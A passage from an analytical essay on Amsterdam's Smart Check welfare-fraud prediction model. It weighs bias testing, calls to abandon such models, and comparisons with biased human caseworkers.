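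Smart Check supports part of the case for testing. The tests revealed a large disparity before the model affected anyone, and the pilot showed that the correction had failed after fewer than 1,600 applications. Rotterdam ran its model for years without knowing of such problems. But testing only limits harm if someone is prepared to act on the results, and mistakes in a live trial harm applicants who did not volunteer for it.

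Algorithm Audit's second condition would not have been enough. Smart Check used neither nationality nor gender, and still produced disparities in both.

#### The case for abandonment

Amnesty International, de Zwart and some welfare recipients think governments should not use AI for such decisions at all. Amsterdam consulted a 15-member council of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age, but in March 2022 it still asked the city to stop, arguing that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

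Part of this objection is statistical, since there are always more subgroups to check and small ones provide too little data. De Zwart also doubts that a government is entitled to judge what citizens will do from records of what others did. Better testing can't answer this deeper objection, which would apply even to a model with equal error rates. It would also apply to much of what caseworkers do, since they rely on experience of earlier applicants.

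The proportionality argument is stronger against some models than others. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, checking everyone means investigating 97 honest applicants for every three dishonest ones. Until 2007 Amsterdam came close to this by visiting every applicant at home. A model that found most of the fraud while sparing most honest applicants could therefore reduce intrusion. Smart Check instead increased the number of investigations without improving their success rate, which was enough reason to stop using it even if the disparities in the pilot were due to chance.

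#### The case against the caseworkers

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that by dropping it, the city also chose to return to caseworkers it had found to be biased. Chen asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

The comparison is fair, but "no fairer" leaves out which groups the errors affected. The caseworkers' errors fell more on Dutch nationals and women, while the first model's fell more on migrants and men. Someone who worries most about groups that already face discrimination had reason to prefer the caseworkers to that model. After the pilot, the caseworkers and the model had similar faults and accuracy, so the model offered little benefit for its cost.

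A model is at least easier to examine than a caseworker. An auditor can run a substitution test on it, and the first version of the application won't affect the result for the second. Caseworkers differ from one another and may behave better while someone is watching. But one faulty model can repeat the same mistake across a whole country, whereas a prejudiced caseworker affects only the people on their list. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the recipients' council, saw no need to defend either the model or the caseworkers. She agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and added that the council had always said so.

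De Zwart suggested that the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A false positive would then lead to an unnecessary letter, and the most serious error would be missing someone who is entitled to welfare. The city would still have to compare the algorithm's performance across groups, because training data from past applicants would be least informative about people who never apply.
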